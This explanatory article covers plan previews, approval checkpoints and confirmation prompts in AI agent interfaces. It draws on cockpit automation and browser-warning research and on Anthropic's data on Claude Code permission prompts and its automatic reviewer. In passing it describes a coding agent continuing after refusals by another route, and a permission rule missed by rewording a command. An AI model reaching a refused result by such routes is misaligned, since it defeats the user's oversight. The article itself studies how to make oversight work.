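# Plan previews, approval checkpoints and confirmation prompts in AI agent interfaces

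## How an agent asks before it acts

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running commands, editing files or operating a browser. A wrong action can delete a folder, spend money or send private data to a stranger, so most agents ask a person for permission at some point in their work. These requests take several forms. A plan preview shows the agent's steps before it takes them. An approval checkpoint pauses the agent during the task until a person has reviewed the work so far or the next stage. A confirmation prompt, which many products call a permission prompt, lets a person approve or reject a single action.

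Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Fifteen of them ask for approval while the agent runs. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may access, and 14 let users write rules for the agent. Wang, Li and Tian argue that boundaries and rules are not enough, because nobody can list in advance every permission a task will need when new sub-goals emerge and the agent has to replan.

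### One trip, four points

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to a two-day conference in Lisbon and to email the itinerary to the colleagues who are going. The interface can involve the user at four points.

Before work starts, the user sees a plan: find a flight that arrives the evening before, choose a hotel near the venue, pay with the saved card, send the itinerary. The user can approve the plan, remove a step, add a condition (no connecting flights) or reject it before any money is spent. Several products have a plan mode, in which the agent may investigate and propose actions but may not change anything until the user approves. The user can also set standing rules at this point that allow a kind of action, forbid it or require the agent to ask first. For example, the user might let the agent search without permission but require it to ask before every payment.

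When the agent pauses between stages, it has finished its search and shows the user three flights and a hotel, with a recommendation. The user can see real fares and departure times, and can pick an option, change the budget or ask for another search. If the user rejects the results, a few minutes of searching are lost.

The next request comes just before a single action, such as paying €412 to a named airline or sending an email to six listed addresses. The user can allow or deny it. Some prompts add a third button that allows all later actions of the same kind. Payments and emails are consequential actions, meaning they are hard or impossible to undo, or they affect money, other people or private data.

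After an agent has booked a hotel and emailed colleagues, the user has a receipt, a copy of the email and perhaps a log of its actions. The user can cancel the hotel if the rate permits and send a correction, but cannot take back what the colleagues have already read. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request that arrives after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

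Developers who work with coding agents already spread their attention in a similar way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and sorted their supervision into control beforehand (settings, deny lists, instructions), joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. Live monitoring was rare. Most of the developers never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked, and the researchers suspect this was because the developers handed over small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The interview questions also followed the order before, during and after, so the four forms of supervision partly reflect how the interviews were structured.

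Requests also differ in what triggers them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists a rule in the application's specification, the agent's uncertainty, and a coordinating program that detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. If a rule covers every payment, the traveller will see a prompt even when the agent has misread the dates and is confident it is right. A prompt that depends on the agent's uncertainty would not appear in that case.

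### Acting on a yes, or acting unless there is a no

Engineers classified such arrangements long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms, set out ten levels of automation, from a person who does the entire task to a computer that acts alone. The table below applies the middle levels to the Lisbon booking and follows the wording in a presentation at GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft.

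| Level | Division of work | In the booking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The computer offers options and suggests one | The agent recommends a flight and the user books it |
| 4 | The computer selects an action; the person chooses whether to perform it | The agent fills in the form and the user presses "pay" |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves | The agent pays after the user clicks "allow" |
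| 6 | The computer performs the action unless the person stops it within a given time | The agent announces the payment and makes it after 60 seconds |
| 7 | The computer acts and informs the person afterwards | The agent pays and forwards the receipt |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person if asked | The agent pays and mentions it only in answer to a question |

A confirmation prompt is at level 5, as is a cockpit system whose proposals a pilot must approve. Level 6 looks similar on the screen, since both display an intended action and a way to refuse it, but they differ when the user does nothing. A level 5 agent waits, which delays the task, while a level 6 agent treats silence as consent and may buy a non-refundable ticket while the user is away. A user who clicks "allow" without reading has in effect moved a level 5 design to level 7.

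An approved plan is harder to place on the scale. The plan as a whole is at level 5, because nothing happens until the user agrees. After that, each step may run at level 7, and the user learns of a payment from the receipt. The scale also gives one number to what may be several kinds of work. An agent can search flights without supervision but still need a click before it pays.

### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

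Approval is meaningful only if the person has a reasonably accurate picture of what is going on. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness. In the usual account, published in 1995, Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant cues, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to work with AI agents.

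In the booking, perception means noticing that the prompt names a 05:50 departure. Understanding means realising that the fare is non-refundable and that no train reaches the airport in time. Projection means foreseeing that, after paying, the agent will look for a hotel beside the airport for the night before and then send all the arrangements to six people. A prompt that shows only the payment can support perception quite well but leave understanding and projection to guesswork.

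Lou and colleagues argue that with earlier automation, projection usually concerned a well-specified next step, whereas an agent's path develops as it works and intermediate results redirect it. They add that two parties can agree on every fact and still expect different futures because they weigh the goals differently. For example, an agent may rank flights by price when the traveller would pay €60 more to sleep until seven. They use "projection congruence" for the degree to which person and agent anticipate similar futures and give the competing goals similar weight.

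Part of the uncertainty comes from the software the agent operates. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that an agent sees only part of that software's state: windows change independently of the agent, permission dialogs appear after it has formed its plan, and some facts emerge only after a tool call succeeds. For example, the €412 fare may sell out while the user is reading the plan.

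The rest comes from the model, which can act differently even when nothing around it has changed. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which the answer depends on facts from several pages. Ten runs of the same agent on the same question produced on average between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions. The runs often diverged early, and for the Llama model they did so at the second step in about half of the tasks. Some of this variation is harmless, since searches made in a different order can reach the same answer, but accuracy was lower where the runs varied more. The agents answered 82 to 87% of questions correctly where their runs followed at most two sequences, and 41 to 65% where they followed four or more. The gap remained after Mehta controlled for difficulty.

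Mehta's count covers agents answering questions, which is very different from buying tickets, and it doesn't show how far an approved plan would narrow the spread. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) starts from the same behaviour in more practical terms: under identical starting conditions, an agent may call entirely different tools or give users contradictory information. Mehta proposes running the agent three times and accepting an answer only when all three runs agree. That works for questions but not for buying a ticket, because each run would buy another one.

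*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) hypothesizes that the sequence of tools an agent calls stays much steadier than the arguments it passes to them. If so, a preview of the Lisbon trip would be fairly reliable about the steps "search, pay, send" but much less reliable about which fare, which card and which six addresses. Errors in those details do the damage, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch them.

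A plan is therefore a prediction of what the agent will do, but people tend to treat it as a fixed set of steps. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues judged an agent's finished work partly by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One said that he looked at the plan, objected to what he disliked and did not care what happened in between. Users would want to know when the plan changes, so the agent should ask the traveller again if the agreed flight is gone and it has chosen another.

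### Two jobs for one request

An approval request can let a person stop a wrong action, or see where the work is going and redirect it. *Agent-Native Applications* gives a reason for each: some actions are high-stakes or irreversible, and sometimes the agent needs an ambiguity resolved before it spends substantial effort on the wrong path.

Stopping a wrong payment is easiest at the last second, when the amount and payee are fixed and the prompt can show them exactly, but redirecting the agent is easiest at the start. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that it is better to settle a design up front than to change code later. Another had found that an agent corrected halfway does not get back on track, so he stops it, rewrites the instructions and begins again. A prompt that shows the exact payment can help the traveller notice a wrong card, but it comes too late to be a good place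 to mention a dislike of early flights.

How to measure success also depends on the purpose of the request. A traveller who reads a plan and approves it unchanged still benefits from knowing what to expect. A prompt meant to stop dangerous actions should be judged by how many of them it stops.

### Why the approval rate says little

Seen that way, approval is a detection task, like screening luggage. Most requests are safe, a few are dangerous, and the reviewer has to tell them apart. The approval rate is the share of all requests that people approve, whether the actions are safe or not. The catch rate is the share of actions that should be stopped that the reviewer does stop. Take 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous:

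| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous requests stopped | Catch rate | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 99% | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Refuses ten at random | 99% | 0.1 on average | 1% on average | 9.9 on average |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 10 | 100% | 990 |

Approval rates are a poor guide to how well a reviewer checks requests. If 1% of requests are unsafe, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, as does one who refuses 1% at random, while one who reads nothing and lets every request through approves 100%. Accuracy is hardly better, since the reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. The catch rate, which is the share of unsafe requests refused, distinguishes these three reviewers. But refusing everything also gives a catch rate of 100%, so the share of safe requests refused is also needed.

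If p is the share of requests that are dangerous, c the catch rate and f the share of safe requests refused, then the approval rate is (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − c). When p is 1%, raising the catch rate from 0 to 100% lowers the approval rate by one percentage point. Refusing one more of every hundred safe requests lowers it by almost as much.

In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent working in email, cloud documents and procurement. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. In one scenario, the user has allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file that it built from raw invoice rows. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the tool is permitted and the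 recipient is approved. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 91.7% of the legitimate requests and 55.0% of the unsafe ones. Those who saw the user's original restriction, the exact action, its history and a statement of the combined effect approved 85.8% and 24.2%. A plain log of the same facts in time order reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. The remaining difference was within the margin of uncertainty.

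At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 requests were dangerous, users of the conventional prompt would approve about 913 requests and users of the fuller display about 852. Of the 61 fewer approvals, about 58 would have been for safe actions and three for dangerous ones. A company that tracked only its approval rate would see the drop in approvals but not the dangerous actions it prevented. This estimate is rough because, as Hossain and colleagues warn, reviewers who seldom meet a violation may behave differently from the study's volunteers, who met one in every second request.

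Catch rates are also harder to measure. A product's logs record every click on "allow", but someone has to determine separately which of those actions were dangerous, or plant dangerous requests and count how many users approve.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of scrutiny that comes with answering many requests. As requests accumulate, the catch rate falls, but the approval rate barely changes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes users who click "approve" by reflex, but also warns that too few prompts let irreversible damage through. Wang and colleagues note that one request to a coding agent to restructure a login module can set off dozens of prompts. One mechanism behind the fatigue is habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence, which experiments on computer security warnings have measured.

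Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when a deadline was close. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or hurry, and a vendor who mistakes it for growing trust could give the agent wider permissions because of approvals users gave without thinking.

People sometimes approve unsafe requests because they lack information, not because they are tired. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, yet they approved more than half of the unsafe requests when the prompt was a short description. Asking them less often would not have given them the facts they lacked.

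A common way to reduce the number of requests is to set rules that always block some actions and always allow others, so that the person reviews only the rest. If such rules cleared 900 of the 990 safe requests in the example, the person would see 100 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and a perfect reviewer's approval rate would drop to 90%. This depends on the rules allowing no dangerous actions, because the person never sees what they allow. The other remedy is an automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that an automatic reviewer is often the only alternative to constant asking that commercial agents offer, and that users may have little or no control over it.

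## Two precedents in cockpit automation and security warnings

People were responding to approval requests from machines long before AI agents existed. Airline pilots accept or reject changes that the aircraft's computers propose, and computer and phone users decide whether to go past a warning or give an app access to their data. The pilot studies come close to measuring the share of errors people catch, because the experimenters planted the errors and knew which proposals a pilot should refuse. The studies of warnings cover far more people, and some tracked how people responded when the same message appeared repeatedly.

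### Management by consent and management by exception

In his book *Aviation Automation* (1997), the NASA researcher Charles Billings distinguished two ways of sharing control with a pilot, management by consent and management by exception. They correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

When air traffic control radios an instruction (a "clearance") to descend, the pilot enters the new altitude by hand. With a data link, the clearance arrives as a text message that the aircraft's computers can load directly. Under management by consent, the aircraft stays at its present altitude until the pilot accepts the clearance, whereas under management by exception it starts to descend unless the pilot intervenes.

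In a survey of 206 airline pilots, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter found that pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical. Pilots were therefore most willing to give up the approval step when they were busy, which is also when mistakes are easiest to miss. The survey did not measure performance, but 78.2% of the pilots said the automation had surprised them at some point, which suggests that they could not always predict what their aircraft would do.

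Drone operators had similar feelings. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment on human-agent teams, participants identified targets with varying amounts of help from a drone. They performed better, and reported less stress and workload, when the drone proposed identifications for them to confirm, or made identifications they could veto, than when they did most of the identifying themselves. Stress was slightly higher when they could veto than when they had to confirm. One participant disliked having no control and "just reviewing", and another preferred to confirm before the drone acted.

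A right of veto also raises the question of when to use it. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, examines a proposed system that would let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths and leave air traffic controllers to manage the exceptions. A controller who steps in early may disrupt a flight that would have stayed clear of trouble, while one who waits for proof of a problem may have too little time to fix it. Requiring consent avoids this dilemma because nothing happens until the person answers, but it helps only if that person can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

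### The conflicts that pilots missed

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested that ability. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to a series of clearances. Each scenario contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance set a goal that the pilot should have rejected, and in others the goal was fine but the automation carried it out incorrectly.

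Olson and Sarter (1999) divided these conflicts further in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. The table uses their categories and adds an equivalent for each from the Lisbon booking.

| Conflict | In the cockpit | In the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance breaks another flight constraint or a regulation | The fare is above the employer's limit |
| Impossible goal | The clearance is to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft | The flight meant to arrive the evening before lands the next day |
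| Automation does less than expected | The computers carry out only part of the clearance | The agent emails four of the six colleagues |
| Automation does more than expected | The computers also change something the pilot wanted to keep | The agent changes the flight and cancels the hotel |
| Automation acts in an unexpected way | The aircraft follows the clearance by an undesirable method | The agent pays with the wrong card |

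The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the action. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the clearance. Among those faults, they were most likely to miss the ones in which the automation did more than they expected. In an AI agent, this would be an action that goes beyond what the user asked for.

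*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives the example of a pilot preparing to land who changes the runway in the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. On the 757, that change also deletes the altitude limits the crew had set for the descent. The designers did this because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, so the old limits would no longer apply. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to keep to those limits. The pilot sees the correct runway on the display, but the aircraft misses an altitude restriction because it is no longer in the computer.

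Such an error is hard to catch because of how pilots check the automation. Olson describes research showing that pilots in highly automated cockpits look at particular indicators to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. They can then see when an expected result is missing or wrong, but they can miss an extra action because they have no reason to look for it. Similarly, a traveller who approves a flight change will probably check the new departure time but may never look at the hotel booking.

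The other cause was poor feedback. Nearly 25% of the pilots who opened a flight computer page containing the information needed to detect an error still missed the error. Olson blames the layout, a cluttered page of similar-looking numbers. The researchers varied the display between text and graphics, and Olson cites other work showing that people often find a graphic easier than numbers when they have to combine several values, such as those that describe a descent path. Similarly, a prompt that contains every relevant detail somewhere in a long command technically meets the standard for informed consent, but a person may still approve it without seeing the detail that matters.

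Pilots who loaded the clearance automatically also knew less about the current state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some were slow to intervene or looked for a fault in the autopilot, which was following the clearance. A pilot who spends a few seconds entering an altitude by hand may well compare it with the present altitude, and automatic loading can remove that comparison.

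Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found poorer detection among pilots with high trust in air traffic control and among those with low trust in automation. The first finding makes sense, since a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The second is harder to explain, but it suggests that making people suspicious of a machine is not enough to make them good at checking it.

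Pilots with more flying time were not always better at noticing errors. Those least likely to notice that the data-link system had behaved wrongly had between 600 and 1,500 hours in their current type of aircraft. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to replace it. Other research he cites found that the second crew member catches relatively few errors, because both people understand the situation in much the same way.

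### What time pressure does

The crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 shows how little time a crew may have to notice a mistaken entry. The pilots had accepted an unexpected change to a more direct approach. Air traffic control then cleared them to a navigation point named Rozo, and they entered "R" in the flight computer, which selected a beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles in the opposite direction. The aircraft began to turn round as it descended among mountains, and by Olson's account the crew took almost a minute to realise it was heading the wrong way. The computer had followed the entry exactly and had no means of prompting the pilots to confirm that they meant to fly away from the airport where they were about to land.

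A review that Olson cites found that people under time pressure use less information, or use it more superficially. They give more weight to the sources they consider most important and tend to stick with one strategy. This can be reasonable, because someone with ten seconds has to choose what to look at. But it makes them more likely to miss errors outside the obvious places, such as a side effect of the action or a condition further down the page.

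The evidence from other tasks is less consistent. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* tested people judging faces with help from an automated system that sometimes made mistakes. People relied on the system more when they had less time. When its answer was wrong, their accuracy fell from their initial judgement by 44.4% under high time pressure, 45.3% under medium and 31.1% under low. The differences between these drops were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. People did badly even with more time, so removing a deadline would not by itself make them good at correcting the system.

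In another survey of pilots by the same two researchers, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, rather than taking manual control. Similarly, an agent's "deny" button can stop a payment to the wrong hotel, but the user still has to find out why the agent chose that hotel and tell it what to do instead.

### Permission screens and browser warnings

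The pilots were trained professionals who expected to be held responsible for their aircraft. Phone users have less training and usually less reason to study a request. Early versions of Android listed the permissions an app wanted, such as access to contacts or location, before installation. Users could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of online respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean. Some users read and understood the requests, but the screen offered most users little protection.

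A person may not look at the permission list, which calls for a better way to get attention, or may look and still not know what a permission allows an app to do, which calls for a better explanation. The list also came at a bad time, after the user had chosen the app and wanted to install it. Android 6.0, released in 2015, moved the more sensitive requests to the moment when an app first needs the access, which gives the user more context but also causes more interruptions.

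*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that people do not ignore every security message. The study examined more than 25 million displays of security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The warnings covered websites suspected of distributing malicious software, phishing sites (which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords) and failures of SSL, the system that checks a site's identity and encrypts the connection.

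Firefox users continued past about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings, and Chrome users past about a quarter. Users continued past about a third of SSL warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Most people therefore heeded every kind of warning in the study except Chrome's SSL warning. Because these were ordinary users browsing with no experimenter present, the result is strong evidence that people don't inevitably ignore warnings.

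SSL warnings probably did so much worse because they are more often false alarms. Many appear because the owner of a harmless site has let a certificate expire or set it up incorrectly, whereas malware and phishing warnings usually indicate a real threat. People who have ignored several SSL warnings without any bad result have some reason to ignore the next one. The share of people who continue past an SSL warning is also a poor measure of error, just as an approval rate is, because some of them were right to continue.

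False alarms cannot explain the difference between the two browsers, since both are used on the same web. Firefox's warning looked different and took more clicks to pass. Firefox could also remember an exception, so someone who regularly visited a site with a bad certificate might see the warning once, while a Chrome user would see it repeatedly. The two browsers also have different users. Akhawe and Felt could not separate all these causes with field data, but they concluded that a warning's design can strongly affect what people do.

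In an earlier laboratory study, *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) compared active browser warnings, which interrupt users and require a choice, with passive ones, which appear without blocking the page. They sent simulated phishing messages to 60 participants, and 97% fell for at least one. Of those who then saw an active warning, 79% heeded it. Only one participant heeded the passive warning.

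### Habituation and warnings that change

Interruptions become less effective with repetition. People can habituate to them without deciding to ignore them, much as they stop noticing the hum of a refrigerator. The brain spends less effort on a signal that has never led to anything, and a security warning can become such a signal even if the user still believes that security matters.

Anderson, Kirwan, Jenkins and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, observed habituation with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and declined further with more showings. It fell much less with "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown. A separate experiment that tracked mouse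 cursor movements gave the same result.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) used brain imaging and eye tracking to measure responses to warnings over a five-day working week. Because people in a scanner have nothing at stake, the study also included a three-week field experiment. During the working week, attention to the warnings declined but recovered at least partly between days. Again, changing the warnings' appearance reduced the decline.

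In the field experiment, people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. Over the three weeks, they became substantially less likely to heed the warnings. The decline was slower for people whose warnings changed in appearance, and at the end they still heeded more warnings than the others did. Varying a warning's appearance therefore slows habituation outside the laboratory as well as in it, but does not stop it.

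People can also notice a dialog without reading it. A new colour or border may draw the eye to the box but not to the one word that has changed. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) tested this more directly in *Harder to Ignore?* by having people respond to the same dialog repeatedly, then changing the text in one of its fields. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third of its earlier level. Several designs that drew attention to the field also lost some of their effect with repetition, but two that forced people to interact with the field did not.

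This fits what happened to the pilots whose aircraft loaded clearances automatically. In both cases people seem to have noticed more when the task made them handle the information. When an agent sends money, the interface might ask the user to type the amount or choose the payee from a list, instead of pressing the same button each time. Requiring this for every file edit would be intolerable, and people who had to do it for hundreds of harmless actions might learn to copy the amount without thinking.

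Herley (2009) offered an explanation for ignored warnings besides habituation. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, he argued that users often reject security advice for sound economic reasons, because following it takes effort every day while the harm it prevents is rare. Certificate errors were one of his examples, because practically all the ones users encountered were false alarms.

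Suppose one request in 500 is dangerous and each request takes ten seconds to read properly. A person who never makes a mistake will spend about 83 minutes reading for every dangerous action caught. That time is well spent if the action would have emptied a bank account, but not if it would have created an unwanted file that takes a minute to delete. Asking less often about harmless actions reduces the reading time, whereas changing the colour of the prompt does not.

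### From pilots and browsers to agents

The problem that carries over most directly to agents is the frequency of warnings, and agents may make it worse. The recovery between working days in the study by Vance and colleagues suggests that time away from a warning helps. A browser user might go weeks without seeing a malware warning, but a coding agent can produce dozens of prompts within a single task. Determining whether the catch rate falls over a coding session requires data from agents themselves.

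Real danger is rare among security warnings, as it is among AI agents' approval requests, but every scenario in Olson and Sarter's cockpit experiment contained a conflict. The pilots did not have to find one bad proposal among hundreds of good ones, yet they still missed many conflicts. Like the volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, they needed fewer requests and better information, above all about side effects they would not think to look for.

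Pilots and agent users face different kinds of time pressure. An aircraft keeps moving while the pilot reads, whereas an agent that needs consent can usually wait. Its user may be in a hurry because of a deadline or because the work has stopped, but can turn to something else with little risk. An agent that acts after a countdown loses this advantage.

The browser warnings that people heeded, such as those for malware, had another advantage over most confirmation prompts. They appeared because the browser had already found evidence of danger, and they recommended leaving the page. An agent may ask permission just because it is about to run a command or send an email, whether or not anything is wrong, and the user has to find any problem. Refusing is also more disruptive, because someone who leaves a suspicious website can often find another, while someone who refuses an agent's request holds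 up a task they asked for. Ordinary prompts are therefore unlikely to stop people as often as Firefox's phishing warnings did.

In other respects, the agent's user is better placed than the people in these studies. Someone who asked for a trip to Lisbon has a better idea of what should happen than most people do when they see a certificate error in a browser. The user can also ask the agent what it is about to do and why, whereas Olson listed the lack of such communication among the main weaknesses of cockpit automation. However, the agent's answer may be wrong, and a fluent explanation could persuade someone to approve a bad action.

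Pilots, however, had the advantage of training on a particular aircraft whose software followed fixed rules they could learn. An AI agent may do the same task differently on another day. People who use agents are therefore likely to have even more difficulty than pilots did with projection, or forming expectations, and experience with the agent may do less to reduce it.

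## Confirmation prompts in Claude Code and what people miss

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer describes a task, usually in a terminal window, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can copy files, start programs or contact other machines. Until August 2026, it asked for approval by default before most actions that could change something. New sessions now normally start with an automatic reviewer instead of the prompts, but users can still choose the older arrangement, called Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Anthropic has published usage figures for these prompts and a test of whether people notice a dangerous command. The browser studies left open whether people catch fewer bad requests as a coding session goes on, and the test bears directly on that question.

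### What the prompt shows

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, describes Claude Code as read-only by default and requiring explicit approval for higher-impact actions such as editing files and running commands. The table follows Anthropic's documentation page *Configure permissions* as it stood in May 2026.

| Action | Does the agent ask first? | How long "don't ask again" lasts |
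|---|---|---|
| Read or search files | No | Not applicable |
| Run a shell command | Yes | Permanently, for that command in that project |
| Create or edit a file | Yes | Until the session ends |

Some shell commands only display information, such as the contents of a folder, and these also run without a prompt.

Anthropic illustrates the prompt with an agent about to run a project's tests. The box has the heading "Bash command", a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. The user can answer "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", or "No". Recent versions add an option that approves the command and sends later commands to the automatic reviewer.

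"Don't ask again" creates a standing rule, such as `npm test *`. The asterisk stands for any further text, so this rule covers every command that begins with `npm test`, which is fairly narrow. A rule for `python *` would be very broad, because a Python program can delete files, upload data or start other commands. Users can also write rules by hand. Because a rule matches the wording of a command, it can miss the same action written another way. Anthropic warns that a rule against `git push`, which uploads code, does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing.

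Answering "No" refuses only the proposed action and does not rule out other ways of reaching the same result. If the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working. Otherwise, it stops. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when it stopped asking and kept working. The practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits behind the refusals.

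The prompt leaves the user to work out what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A developer can read the whole prompt without seeing the code they are approving.

### How users adapted

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of confirmation prompts. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

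A 97% approval rate on its own is consistent with both careful and careless users. The rise since March is slightly stronger evidence of carelessness. Users were exempting more and more commands from review over those months, and if they exempted mostly routine ones, the remaining prompts should have been more questionable and users should have refused more of them. But newer models may also have made fewer bad requests, and Anthropic did not say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

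Users' settings are better evidence, because changing a setting takes a deliberate step. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a shell allow-rule by hand, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers equivalent in practice. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. About half of active users have in effect switched off the check on shell commands if the percentages cover all of them, and about a quarter have if they cover only those who wrote a rule.

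A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses confirmation prompts. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments where the agent cannot cause damage. Sixty-two percent of users have either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

These choices also affect how to read the approval rate, because the 97% covers only the requests that users still see.

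### One dangerous command per tester

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

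Only 143 of them refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. With this many people, chance would shift that figure by only about two percentage points either way, so any serious doubt about it has to be about how the study was set up.

The automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had refused. The table's other figures are calculated by subtraction.

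| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also suggests that requiring both the reviewer and the tester to allow a command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it let through. That 5% is only six commands, but the pattern suggests that some commands looked harmless to both. A person who clicks through prompts is therefore a poor backup for the automatic reviewer, because they are less likely to catch the commands it misses than the ones it already blocks.

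Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the testers or the reviewer refused during the study, and its figures for the reviewer's false alarms come from other data. This omission matters less for the testers, because excessive caution cannot explain a catch rate as low as 13.6%.

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like approval fatigue, and it fits the habituation that researchers have measured with security warnings. But testers who had seen few prompts still missed about five dangerous commands out of six, so fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work, or they may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic did not publish the commands, so outsiders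 cannot judge how obvious the danger was.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. It published the study in its announcement that auto mode, its automatic reviewer, would become the default a week later, and used the low score for human review as part of its argument for the change. The figures could still be accurate, but Anthropic chose the commands, the setting and the comparison.

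Willison (2026), a software developer who discussed the announcement on his blog, agreed that constant confirmation does not make people behave safely. He noted that the reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in content that the agent reads. He also reproduced the source note on Anthropic's chart, which describes the participants as "paid developers", whereas the article's text describes them as professional testers. The difference matters because someone who seldom uses a shell may read a destructive command carefully and see nothing wrong.

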